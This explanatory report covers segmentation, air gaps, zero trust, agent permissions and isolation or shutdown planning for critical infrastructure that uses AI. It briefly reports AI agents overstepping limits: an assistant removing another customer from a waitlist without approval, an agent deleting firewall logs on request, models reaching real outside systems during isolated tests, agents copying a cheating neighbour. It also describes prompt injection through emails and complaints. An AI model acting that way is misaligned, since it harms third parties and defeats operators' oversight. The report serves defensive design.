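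CISA and its partners would prefer to show the AI's performance on the operators' existing control screens, but information from an AI outside the plant would then need a route back in. A separate monitor on the same desk, connected only to the outside network, lets operators read the AI's advice without that route, though it adds some clutter.

Hospitals can use much the same pattern for ordinary office systems. A scan archive can send copies of images to an AI server that has no permission to open or change the originals. The AI server has to send its findings back to the radiologist's screen, but it can send them as a short form with fixed fields, which a simple program checks before displaying it. A hijacked AI server could still send false findings, but it couldn't delete the scans.

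### AI in the control loop

An AI that controls a pump directly can't work this way. It has to measure the flow, send a command to set the pump's speed and measure the flow again, and an outward-facing diode blocks the command. NCSC says that analytics and business systems should observe operational technology and never command it, so operators need to treat an AI that does send commands as part of the control system, with the same testing and change controls.

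An AI that controls a fast process has to run close to the machinery. The experimental pendulum described earlier needed a command every 4 milliseconds, which a distant data centre could not reliably provide. But moving the AI inside the plant changes the results of the reachability example. An AI in the control zone could immediately contact the operator-screen server, the engineering workstation and both controllers, and the diode at the plant's edge would not stop it.

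Microsegmentation addresses this by drawing boundaries inside a zone, down to single devices or even single values. The utility could limit the AI to contacting the pump controller, reading 40 measurements and changing three settings. The AI then couldn't contact the chlorine controller directly. NCSC also recommends checking messages against a "known good" pattern. For a pump, that might be a speed between 40% and 100%, in the expected format and from the expected sender. The check should run on a device that the AI can't alter.

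Some processes, such as a cooling system that changes its valves every five minutes, are slow enough for an AI outside the plant to control. A small program inside the plant can regularly check a server in the intermediate network for new settings from the AI, check that they are within limits, and pass them to the controller. This follows the NCSC's advice that all connections should start from inside the plant, so outsiders have no open entry point to attack. However, the AI's commands still get in, and a bad command within the limits does as much harm as it would over any other connection.

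For both arrangements, CISA and its partners want time limits that suit the process, thresholds for returning to conventional control, and points at which a person has to approve changes to the control logic. The controller should also reject old commands. If the network delivers an order to speed up a pump ten minutes late, the tank may already be full. New versions of the model should be installed only after they have been reviewed and engineers have tried them on test equipment, since a permanent update connection would let the supplier, or someone impersonating it, replace the model at any time.

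### Checking every request

NIST points out that boundaries between zones don't stop an intruder from moving around within a zone. Zero trust, an approach to security, tries to close this gap. No system gets access just because it is on the right network, and each request has to come from an identified user or program with permission to make it. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other parts of the US government, applies this approach to plants and assumes that an attacker has already got in.

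The main difficulty is old equipment. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so a controller may execute any correctly formed command, whoever sent it. Replacing every controller would take years. CISA therefore suggests putting the identity check in front of the equipment, for example in a jump host, a well-protected computer that all remote users must pass through. Suppliers can get access for a single maintenance session instead of a permanent login.

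CISA generally prioritizes digital signatures over encryption inside a plant. A signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it but leaves the message readable, so an expired certificate doesn't have to halt the process.

Strict checks can be dangerous in an emergency. If the login system fails while pressure is rising, an operator still has to be able to open a valve. CISA calls for emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks, with tight time limits and close auditing. NCSC says any attempt to use one should trigger the highest level of alarm. AI agents should presumably never have access to these accounts.

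NIST considers zero trust most practical at level 3 and above, where the equipment is newer, and advises operators to consider what happens if the checking system is slow or unavailable. A plant that verifies every command through a cloud service depends on one more outside system. Identity checks also don't show whether a request is sensible, so an AI agent that has misunderstood its task will still pass them if its credentials are valid.

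### Limits for AI agents

Agents therefore need limits on what they may do as well as on where they may connect. The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from four other countries. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Many institutions will want to use agents for more than that, and the rest of the advice is useful to them too.

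Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with keys that no other agent or person uses. This avoids the problem with shared accounts described earlier. The institution keeps a register of approved agents and refuses requests from any others. An agent also shouldn't be able to write to the logs that record its actions.

Permissions should cover only the current task, and software should check them at each request. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses, and the agent then changes customer accounts because its old approval is still in effect.

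An expiry time and a cap on actions together limit the damage from a stolen key. Suppose a bank's agent can pay up to 30 invoices an hour, each for up to $500, and its key expires after two hours. A thief who steals a fresh key can take at most 30 × $500 × 2 = $30,000. The expiry does nothing if a hijacked agent can renew its own key, so renewal should depend on something outside the agent's control, such as a person assigning it a new task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

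An approved list of tools limits which software the agent can use, and firewall rules can similarly limit which destinations it can reach. The maintenance agent would be allowed only two, the planner and the historian copy. An agent that needs to browse the web is much harder to confine this way, which is a good reason to keep it away from important systems.

Even a short list leaves the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A better design would check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

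Splitting the work between agents can limit what an attacker can do. One agent might read emails and documents, where an attacker could hide instructions, but be unable to act on its own. Another might carry out actions but accept requests only in a fixed format. A malicious email could still cause the reading agent to submit a false request, but only for a kind of action the format allows.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. The advice for moderate stakes looks weak because language models often make the same mistakes, so approval of a payment by three agents may provide little more assurance than approval by one. A fixed rule, such as a spending limit, is less flexible but doesn't share the agents' errors.

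The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report from August 2026 about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the change. The same mistake on a hospital's waiting list would be much more serious. A firewall would probably have let the changes through, because the assistant needed the booking system for its task. Permission to change only its own user's bookings would have protected the other customer.

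### Does dividing a network limit the damage?

Segmentation very probably helps contain a failing AI system, but there appears to be no good published measurement of how much. CISA calls it one of the most effective security controls for operational technology, but warns that it isn't foolproof, because people can bridge air gaps, misconfigure VLANs and write firewall rules that allow too much. Both statements are the judgement of experienced engineers, without figures to support them.

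The disruptions described earlier offer only limited evidence about how to divide a network. Norsk Hydro isolated its plants from one another, but its smelters needed so little outside information that they might have kept running anyway. Better internal boundaries might have spared some Irish hospitals the nationwide shutdown, though the published accounts don't establish this.

For AI agents, the closest evidence is Vaid's experiment, in which agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than those without one. This suggests that limiting whose work an agent can see would slow the spread of bad behaviour. But Vaid didn't compare divided networks with undivided ones, and the agents shared text rather than control of equipment.

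The effect of segmentation is hard to measure in real institutions. Those that divide their networks carefully probably also install updates quickly and train their staff well, so in a simple comparison the benefits of all three would look like the effect of segmentation. Attacks that stop at a boundary also tend to go unreported. A fairer test would have the same team attack one network before and after its owner divides it, and count the assets the team reaches each time. Security companies may well have such results from their work for clients, but they rarely have a reason to publish them.

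### A wrong answer through an approved channel

No boundary can block a harmful message that looks exactly like a useful one. Suppose a town uses 2 million litres of water an hour, which its pumps can supply at 80% speed. An AI with faulty data sets them to 60%, which supplies only 1.5 million. Every firewall passes the command, because it comes from the right program, goes to the right controller and is within the permitted range of 40% to 100%. A reservoir holding 6 million litres could cover the shortfall for 12 hours before it ran dry.

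Checking the results of an AI's commands catches failures that checking only the commands would miss. If a level gauge that doesn't rely on the AI's data sounds an alarm at 5 million litres, the operators hear it after two hours. That leaves them ten hours, well over the three a crew needs to take over by hand.

Language is harder to check than numbers. A program can reject a pump speed of 400%, but it can't easily tell whether a paragraph of maintenance advice is sound. Prompt injection can also come through a channel that has to stay open, such as customers' complaints about water pressure. Fixed forms with a limited choice of answers reduce the problem, but they make language models less useful.

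People can also carry a wrong answer across a boundary. The hijacked maintenance agent can't reach the pump controller through the data diode, but it can still write an order telling a crew to close a main valve for repairs. If the order looks routine, the crew may well follow it. A phone call to the control room before closing the valve would probably stop them.

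## Does an air gap hold, and can AI run behind one?

An air gap should stop any attack that has to arrive over a network, including one that a firewall would let through. But many networks that their owners consider air-gapped have outside connections, and people carry files into the ones that don't. AI makes an air gap harder to maintain because it needs new versions, test data and sometimes a supplier's help.

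### Connections that people forget

Forgotten connections often start as a convenience, and the network diagram may show none of them. A technician fits a cellular modem to a distant pump to avoid driving out for every alarm, then changes jobs. A supplier gets a remote login to install equipment and keeps the login for maintenance. An engineer uses a laptop on the office wireless network in the morning and plugs it into a controller in the afternoon.

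A water utility that separates its plant network from its office network can still be open to attack if a controller is wired directly to a cellular modem, because the modem bypasses the office network. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July 2026, and that controllers connected this way were the most common targets. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) reports that CISA published instructions in August for finding such systems.

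Attackers can also get in through suppliers' logins. *Survey Identifies Gaps in Securing OT Access* reports that 73% of organisations let third parties into their operational technology, and that an average of 77 third parties have such access. If each of the 77 independently had a 1% chance a year of losing its login to an attacker, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁷, or about 54%. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly targeted such suppliers in 2025.

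Many operators couldn't list these routes. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 people who work in industrial security. About 31% said their organisation lacked a formal central inventory of remote access points. Only 17% reported no cloud use in either their plant or office networks. Half of the reported incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, although only about 70 respondents had had an incident.

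AI developers can make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected its Claude models to the internet during cybersecurity tests meant to run in isolation, and that the models had got into real outside systems.

Operators can test whether an air gap exists. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly trying to connect into and out of the isolated network, and alerting staff if an attempt succeeds. These tests detect only what is connected at the time, so they can miss a laptop that someone connects once a week. They can also miss a modem attached to a single controller. Walking the site and checking mobile phone bills for unexplained SIM cards may work better.

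### How many industrial systems are exposed

Published counts of industrial systems exposed to the internet differ by a factor of about 100. A report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory found 19.6 million industrial devices and services on the internet in 2024, up 332% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) found about 180,000 exposed internet addresses in a typical month of 2025, with little change over the year.

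Much of the difference comes from the counting method. The larger figure covers a whole year and counts every device and service separately, an average of 11 for each address. Industrial devices often change address, so a yearly total can include the same one several times. Umbelino counts addresses monthly and includes only those that respond to one of 15 industrial protocols, the languages this equipment uses. This leaves out controllers that show the internet only an ordinary web page. The 332% rise also looks exaggerated, because the number of addresses behind it rose by only 42%. Many of the exposed systems control heating and ventilation in buildings rather than power stations or waterworks.

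Neither count measures how many owners believed their systems were isolated. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) comes closer, reporting that 81% of the company's assessments found poor separation between office and plant networks. In 73% of all incidents Dragos has responded to, attackers used stolen credentials for a jump host or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted remote connection. Dragos sells industrial security, and the companies that hire it may have weaker networks than average or may be more careful.

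Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Kaspersky's antivirus products blocked threats from the internet on 7.61% of the industrial computers they protected. A computer can't encounter such a threat without a direct or indirect route to the internet, so at least that share had one. The true share is probably much higher, because most connected computers won't encounter a threat in any given quarter.

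Outside connections are clearly common, but there appears to be no good estimate of how many supposedly air-gapped networks have one. Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks told Help Net Security that "the persistent assumption of isolation" leads organisations to start defending themselves only after an attacker has reached the plant floor. Zou's company sells the alternative, but the point is sensible. Operators who wrongly believe their plant is air-gapped may be worse off than those who know it isn't, because nobody is watching the connection.

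### Stuxnet

Stuxnet got past a real air gap. Zetter's testimony to a US congressional hearing, *Fully Operational* (2025), explains that the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz had no direct internet connection, so the attackers needed an insider to carry the code in. It probably arrived in late 2007. The code did damage only where it found one particular arrangement of equipment. At Natanz it made the centrifuges malfunction for short periods, weeks apart, so that the damage looked like ordinary trouble.

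Stuxnet fed the control room false readings and disabled the safety system that should have shut the centrifuges down. Engineers knew something was wrong but couldn't find the cause. If they had wiped a controller and loaded a clean program, Stuxnet would have infected the new program too. The attack went undiscovered until 2010, when a later version spread far beyond the plant.

The air gap still made the attack much harder. The attackers built their own centrifuges to test the code, and they had to understand uranium gas as well as software. They also couldn't rely on a connection to send new instructions, so the code had to work without them. Very few groups could do all this. An air gap at a town's waterworks may therefore keep out ordinary criminals but not a government that can recruit an employee.

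Stuxnet also shows that an air gap gives no warning when something has crossed it. An air-gapped plant still needs people and instruments that can notice either an intruder or an AI system that has started to misbehave.

### What isolation costs

The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges in its CI Fortify guidance that isolation brings its own risks, such as delays in security patching, operators seeing less of what is happening outside, and greater danger from infected removable media.

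Losing contact with outside networks matters most to plants that pay others to monitor their systems. A utility that sends its logs to a security company loses that monitoring when it disconnects, unless it keeps a data diode that can carry the logs out. It also stops receiving automatic warnings about new attacks. An AI supplier can't see when its model is going wrong at an isolated site, and staff there won't learn that other customers have found the same fault unless someone phones them.

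Once the network connection is gone, removable media such as USB drives become the main way to move files. Staff usually check each drive on a separate scanning computer first, but the agency warns that this computer may also stop getting updates. Suppose staff bring in 20 drives a day for 90 days, and one drive in 1,000 carries malicious software. If the scanner catches 90% of infected drives, the chance that at least one gets through is about 16%. If the scanner is out of date and catches only 60%, the chance rises to 51%. With one drive a day instead of 20, the chance is below 4%, even with the outdated scanner. So an operator that wants to isolate a plant for months should first work out which files have to be carried across the gap.

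Published figures on removable media seem to conflict because they measure different things, and neither gives the risk at an isolated plant, where drives carry nearly all the data that moves in or out. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that its software blocked threats from removable media on only 0.24% of industrial computers, about a thirtieth of the share for threats from the internet. That figure covers threats the software stopped, and many of the computers also had internet access. Help Net Security's *Ransomware and USB attacks are hammering OT systems* reports that one in four incidents handled by Honeywell's response team involved someone plugging in a USB device. Those incidents were serious enough to need help, and the device may have been involved without being the cause. NIST has published a guide to the problem, *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments*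 (2025).

### Missed patches when AI finds flaws quickly

A patch protects a system only if staff install it before attackers can use the flaw it repairs. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI speeds up the work of both defenders and attackers. It helped researchers find the PHP flaws that organisations were hurrying to repair in autumn 2026, and it can help attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack.

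Suppose a plant installs patches every 30 days, and attackers need 60 days to build an attack after a flaw becomes public. The plant always patches in time. If AI cuts the attackers' work to 5 days, a flaw published just after a round of patching leaves the plant vulnerable for about 25 days. A plant that can't patch during 90 days of isolation would be vulnerable for up to 30 days if attackers need 60 days, and up to 85 if they need 5.

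Those 85 days matter only if an attacker can reach the flaw. Isolation removes the network route to all the plant's flaws, including undiscovered ones that can't yet be patched. An attack can still come through removable media, people on the site or malicious software that was there before the isolation began. Such software can't receive new commands, but it may work without them, as Stuxnet did. The flaws become reachable again when the plant reconnects, so staff have to install the missed patches before then.

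Patches are less useful in industrial plants than in offices. Dragos judged that only 3% of the flaws it reviewed in 2025 required immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and 27% weren't worth fixing. A quarter of the published warnings came with neither a patch nor any other remedy, so even a plant with perfect internet access could only have limited who could reach the equipment. But if AI made the number of known flaws ten times larger and the shares stayed the same, the number of urgent flaws would also be ten times larger. A plant that once had two or three urgent repairs to make when its isolation ended might then have 20 or 30.

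### Running AI on an isolated network

An AI system can run behind an air gap if everything it needs is on the same side. Melbourne Water's program at Winneke already does, and the hotel cooling system described earlier probably could. Both work with sensor readings. A language model takes more preparation, because most institutions rent theirs over the internet.

The site first needs the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. Providers of hosted models normally keep their weights private, though some will install a model on a customer's machines. Other developers let anyone download their weights. Staff would download the file on a connected computer and calculate its checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If it matches the checksum the developer publishes, the copy is intact, but a match doesn't show that the model is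 good or that the developer is honest. Files in some formats can also run program code when opened, so staff should choose a format that stores only numbers.

The weights have to fit in the computer's memory. A model with 30 billion weights needs 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to 15 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. That would still fill the memory of the hotel system's computer, leaving no room for the text the model is working on. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes even when compressed, so it requires several specialised processors, and preferably a spare because replacements could be hard to get in a crisis. A server that draws 5 kilowatts uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours in 90 days, and a diesel generator would need roughly 3,000 litres of fuel to supply all of it.

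A local model also needs a licence that works offline and lasts longer than the planned isolation. A licence that staff have to renew online every 30 days would expire a month into a three-month isolation. Staff should also check what data the model uses. A pump scheduler that uses weather forecasts and electricity prices will lose both when the site disconnects, so either someone has to enter them by hand or the program has to work without them.

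New model versions should arrive the way patches do, on checked media, and staff should keep the old version in case the new one is worse. The best downloadable models are a few months behind the best hosted ones, and the strongest of them need expensive hardware. An isolated site then falls further behind between updates. If a site chooses a model that was three months behind on release, tests it for two months before installing it and replaces it once a year, the site is five months behind on the first day, 17 on the last and 11 on average. This lag could be a serious handicap for finding flaws in unfamiliar software, but it probably matters much less for sorting maintenance notes.

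Nobody outside will notice if a local model gets worse, so the institution has to test it. Repeating an old test can reveal damaged files and wrong settings, but not drift, because an unchanged model will give much the same answers to the same questions. To detect drift, staff need to check recent cases. Suppose they check 500 a month by hand, and the model normally gets 4% of them wrong, which is 20 errors. If they investigate whenever they find 30 or more, they will catch a doubling of the error rate about 96% of the time, with a false alarm in about one month in 50. With only 50 cases, a doubling would mean four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. At three minutes a case, checking 500 takes 25 hours a month.

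Running the model locally removes the dependence on the provider but not the model's own errors. A model that misreads a faulty gauge will do so whether it runs on site or in a distant data centre. A local model has the advantage of changing only when staff change it, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a hosted model. But a provider with thousands of customers may hear about an error sooner. Either way, the site needs a fallback that works without the model.

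### The dispute over connection

One argument for disconnecting vital systems, or being ready to, is that most other defences depend on recognising an attack. *Critical industries need to know how to isolate, rather than ignore* (Grove, 2026) describes how state-sponsored hackers got into an Australian infrastructure provider and obtained the credentials of active users, including the IT staff guarding the network. They then waited and collected information for sabotage. An intruder with a valid login looks like an employee to most security software, but the login is useless from abroad if the system is disconnected. The same is true of the stolen VPN and jump-host credentials in Dragos's cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports CISA's argument that this preparation also helps in other emergencies, such as storms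 and ordinary breakdowns.

Defenders of connection reply that the intruder may already be inside. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that isolation isn't enough for organisations without control inside their own networks. Finding an intruder takes monitoring, and good monitoring often depends on specialists elsewhere. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. His company sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy a lot of it probably have better staff too, so monitoring alone probably doesn't explain the whole 37-day difference. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) provides some independent support. CISA's testers attacked a water utility and a government body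 with nearly identical methods and got far into both, but the utility responded much better.

Many services also consist largely of exchanging information with other organizations. A bank can't approve card payments without messages from other banks, and a hospital needs results from outside laboratories. Small utilities may have no engineer who can repair a controller, so cutting off the supplier's remote access could turn a one-hour repair into a two-day wait. Staff who lose a useful connection sometimes set up their own, which is how some of the forgotten modems got there.

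The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Grove, whose company sells monitoring, supports isolation and wants monitoring to continue behind the boundary. Where complete isolation isn't practical, the Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to strengthen the boundary and prepare to rebuild quickly. The best approach for a site depends mostly on facts its managers can find out.

| Fact about the site | Favours disconnecting | Favours staying connected |
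|---|---|---|
| Outside data needed for the minimum service | Little enough to pass on by phone | A constant supply |
| Repairs | Staff on site can do them | Only a remote supplier can |
| Monitoring | Staff can watch the network from inside | An outside team does it all |
| Files that have to cross | A few a week | Dozens a day |
| Known flaws | Many have no patch | Patches arrive quickly and staff install them |

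A water treatment plant with its own engineers and few files to transfer has good reason to disconnect its controls, or at least to be able to do so within minutes. A hospital would probably keep its records connected but could disconnect the controls for its heating and medical gases. Some of these circumstances can change, for example when a utility trains two people to repair its controllers and no longer needs the supplier's permanent login.

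The hardest thing to estimate is how much a remote connection raises the chance of a serious attack. Suppose the connection saves a utility $200,000 a year in travel and faster repairs, and a serious attack would cost $20 million. The connection is worth keeping if it adds less than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of such an attack. If the utility could disconnect fast enough to halve the damage, the limit would rise to 2 percentage points. No published figures show whether the added risk for a typical utility is below either limit.

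## When should systems be disconnected or shut down, and how are they reconnected?

An operator that normally stays connected can still limit the damage from an intruder or a failing AI system if it can disconnect quickly. To do so, it needs to plan in advance which links to cut, because staff who have to work this out during an emergency may wait too long or cut a link that the service needs.

### Five stages for an electricity company

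The sixth step of the July 2026 guidance for CI Fortify is to write and test an isolation plan. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cutting connections in stages as the threat grows, and give the example of a fictional company that runs power lines. The table's stages come from the guidance. The agencies want operators to set a trigger for each stage in advance but don't suggest any, so the last two columns are only illustrations.

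| Stage | What the company cuts | What it loses | A possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Checks and repairs from home | An official warning of attacks on power companies |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Changes made from office desks | An unexplained login on the office network |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | Live data for the office, and AI that runs there or in a cloud | A confirmed intruder on the office network |
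| 4 | Lower-priority links to other OT networks | Some automatic data exchange, for instance with neighbouring utilities | An attack on a connected utility |
| 5 | Every remaining outside link | All automatic coordination with others | Signs of an intruder close to vital systems |

The first two stages cause little disruption because engineers can still work from the control room. None of the five stages stops AI inside the OT network, so staff have to stop that AI separately if it goes wrong.

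Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate told iTnews that full isolation is "probably the last measure of resilience", but the agencies still want every operator to be capable of it. Staff need permission to skip stages, because cutting off remote workers does little to stop an intruder who is already in the control system.

A useful trigger is an event that staff can observe, such as an unknown account logging in to the jump host. A trigger like "a serious threat" is less useful because staff could argue about whether it has been met.

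Some incidents call for a narrower disconnection. Joint guidance published in January by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes three strategies. A site whose network has no internal divisions has no option but to drop all its outside connections. A well-divided site can cut off only the affected service or supplier, such as a company whose remote logins an attacker has stolen. A site with data diodes may be able to keep sending out readings while it cuts everything else. Under the guidance, organisations with several sites should also identify in advance any data flow whose loss would be unsafe or have national consequences, and protect it so that it can continue.

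### Who gives the order

The person with the authority to disconnect systems may be asleep when an alarm sounds. Northdoor's *When the NCSC Says Act Now, Boards Should Listen*, a consultancy's summary of British guidance, says organisations must settle and rehearse, before a crisis, who can decide. Authority could sensibly be divided by how much disruption each stage causes. A shift supervisor could order stages 1 to 3 without asking anyone, while stages 4 and 5 would need a senior manager or one of two named deputies. If none of them answered within ten minutes, the supervisor would decide. Anyone on duty could be allowed to quarantine an AI agent that has a working fallback, since a mistake would do little harm.

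If each of the three managers answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one answers is 99.2%. But a telephone failure could make all three unreachable at once. iTnews reported that an outage at the Australian company Telstra on July 8, 2026, interrupted data and calls, including emergency calls, for millions of people. Alternatives include radios that don't use the public network and a messenger in a car.

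Staff also need access to the plan when systems are down. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping a secure printed copy, and BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told* reports that Britain's cyber agency gives similar advice. The copy should list the links in the order staff will cut them, with the location of each cable or switch.

An order given by radio or phone needs proof that it is genuine, because an attacker could imitate a manager's voice to make a plant disconnect. The sender might give the stage, the time and the next code from a printed list, and the recipient would read them back. Distant sites also need a standing instruction for when they lose contact. A pumping station might go to stage 3 after an hour without contact and keep pumping under its local rules, but the same instruction would be dangerous at a site that can't run on its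 own.

### When isolation is worth its cost

Suppose isolating a plant costs *C*, and it avoids a loss *L* if an attack is really under way, which has probability *p*. Without isolation, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Isolation is worthwhile when this is greater than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If isolation costs $200,000 in overtime and lost efficiency and would avoid a loss of $5 million, the threshold is 4%. A plant without a good fallback would lose much of its output while disconnected, so isolation might cost it $2 million, which would raise the threshold to 40%.

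Now suppose both plants see an alarm that has a 10% chance of being a real attack. The plant with the fallback should disconnect, spending $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. The other should stay connected, since disconnecting would cost four times the expected loss. A good fallback therefore makes early disconnection affordable, which helps even when the alarm turns out to be false.

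A low threshold for isolating systems means many false alarms. If 25 alarms each have a 4% chance of being real, about 24 will be false, and the 25 isolations together will cost $5 million, the same as one attack. Staff who expect criticism for every false alarm will wait for stronger evidence, even if the plan allows them to act sooner.

The formula assumes that isolation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, because malicious software inside the plant can work without outside instructions, the threshold doubles to 8%. *C* should also include the cost to customers, which a company's own accounts may leave out. An operator can estimate *p* only roughly, by checking how often the same kind of alarm has been real, but thresholds of 4% and 40% are so far apart that a rough estimate will often be enough.

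### Automatic and human triggers

Stock exchanges have long used automatic stops. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* explains that American share trading halts when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The two smaller falls normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and the largest stops it for the rest of the day.

These halts took effect four times in March 2020. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that after trading resumed, prices steadied on average, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. The exchanges' Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and panics often ease after their worst moments even without a halt. The S&P 500 still lost 7.6% and 9.5% on the first two days with halts, according to Fortune's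 *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020).

Critics told Fortune that a known trigger can make nervous investors sell before the market reaches it. The study found the opposite in March 2020, when traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. China's experience fits the criticism better. In January 2016, its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and a full closure when it fell 7%. The triggers were so close that investors had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt. The system closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the authorities suspended the system.

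Attackers can exploit automatic isolation to cause an outage. If a hospital disconnects its patient records after 50 failed logins, an attacker who knows this can trigger the disconnection by entering 50 wrong passwords.

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost heavily in 2012 because it lacked an automatic stop. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, on August 1 Knight's routing program sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. More than 4 million trades resulted. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

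The SEC found that before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case, adds that Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. Its risk-monitoring tool couldn't stop the orders because Knight hadn't linked it to the program that sent them. In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by removing new software from the servers where it was working properly. Stopping the orders first would have given them time to think.

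Power grid operators have even less time. When a fault threatens a whole grid, engineers can limit it by splitting the grid into separate islands, each with its own power stations. If an island uses 1,000 megawatts but generates only 900, the missing 100 megawatts initially come from the energy stored in its spinning generators, which slow down as they lose it. Generators that hold 5,000 megajoules at normal speed would lose 200 megajoules in two seconds, about 4% of their energy, and slow by 2%. That takes the frequency of a European grid from 50 hertz to 49, low enough to require emergency power cuts.

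No operator can weigh the options in two seconds, so engineers decide in advance where to split the grid and which customers to disconnect, and automatic switches carry out the plan. The engineers try to split the grid at lines that carry little power at the time, so that generation and demand nearly match in each island. Network designers can similarly place boundaries where little essential data crosses.

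Employees made the decision to shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021, as the company's chief executive told Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021). Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, an employee found a ransom note on an office system and told the control room's supervisor, who ordered the pipeline to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles were down. Everyone at the company has the authority to stop work if they believe its systems are unsafe.

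Colonial stopped the pipeline in 15 minutes but didn't begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of May 12, more than five days later. Some local lines ran manually in the meantime. Blount defended the shutdown by saying that nobody knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread. That is a fair reason for acting quickly, but the pipeline carried nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, and panic buying and shortages followed. Colonial might have kept pumping if it could have separated the pipeline's controls from its office systems with confidence. According to SecurityWeek, isolation under the American CI Fortify programme aims to avoid a complete shutdown.

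An automatic trigger is better when damage builds up faster than people can respond and the stop is easy to undo, as when an agent suddenly makes ten times its usual number of payments. A person should normally decide when stopping would be disruptive and there are at least a few minutes to think. If a stop would be both urgent and disruptive, an automatic pause can give a person time to decide what to do next.

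### When intruders use AI

Attackers' use of AI is shortening the time defenders have to respond. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30, covers tools such as ARTEX and PentAGI, which use AI agents to automate parts of an attack. The alert calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the US administration's official name for all AI since September 2026. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations. It says the tools exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but work faster, hit more organisations and try more routes into each one.

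Speed changes the decision about isolation because staff can often wait for more evidence. Suppose a two-hour check will show for certain whether an alarm is real. Isolating immediately costs *C*. Waiting costs *p* × (*C* + *D*) on average, where *D* is the damage a real attacker does during the check. Waiting is cheaper if

*D* < *C* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

With *C* at $200,000 and *p* at 10%, the limit is $1.8 million. If an attacker does $300,000 of damage in two hours, waiting costs an average of $50,000, less than the $200,000 cost of isolating at once. If automated tools let the attacker do $3 million of damage in the same time, waiting costs an average of $320,000, and the plant should disconnect before it finishes the check.

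CISA doesn't say how much faster these attacks are, so operators have no number from it to put in the formula. It advises giving named people the authority to take containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. It also suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. Either could trigger the early stages of isolation, which cause little disruption if the alarm is false.

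### Stopping an AI system

Switching off the computer that runs an AI agent may not stop what the agent has started. For example, a water utility might use an agent that sets pump speeds, orders chemicals, and has started three subagents, which are other agents that each do part of its work.

Before operators stop an AI that controls a plant's pumps, they should hand control to the plant's fixed rules and check a gauge to make sure the flow is steady. Otherwise, a pump may hold its last speed when commands stop arriving, whether or not that speed is safe. If there are no fixed rules to fall back on, operators need to bring the pumps to a safe state first.

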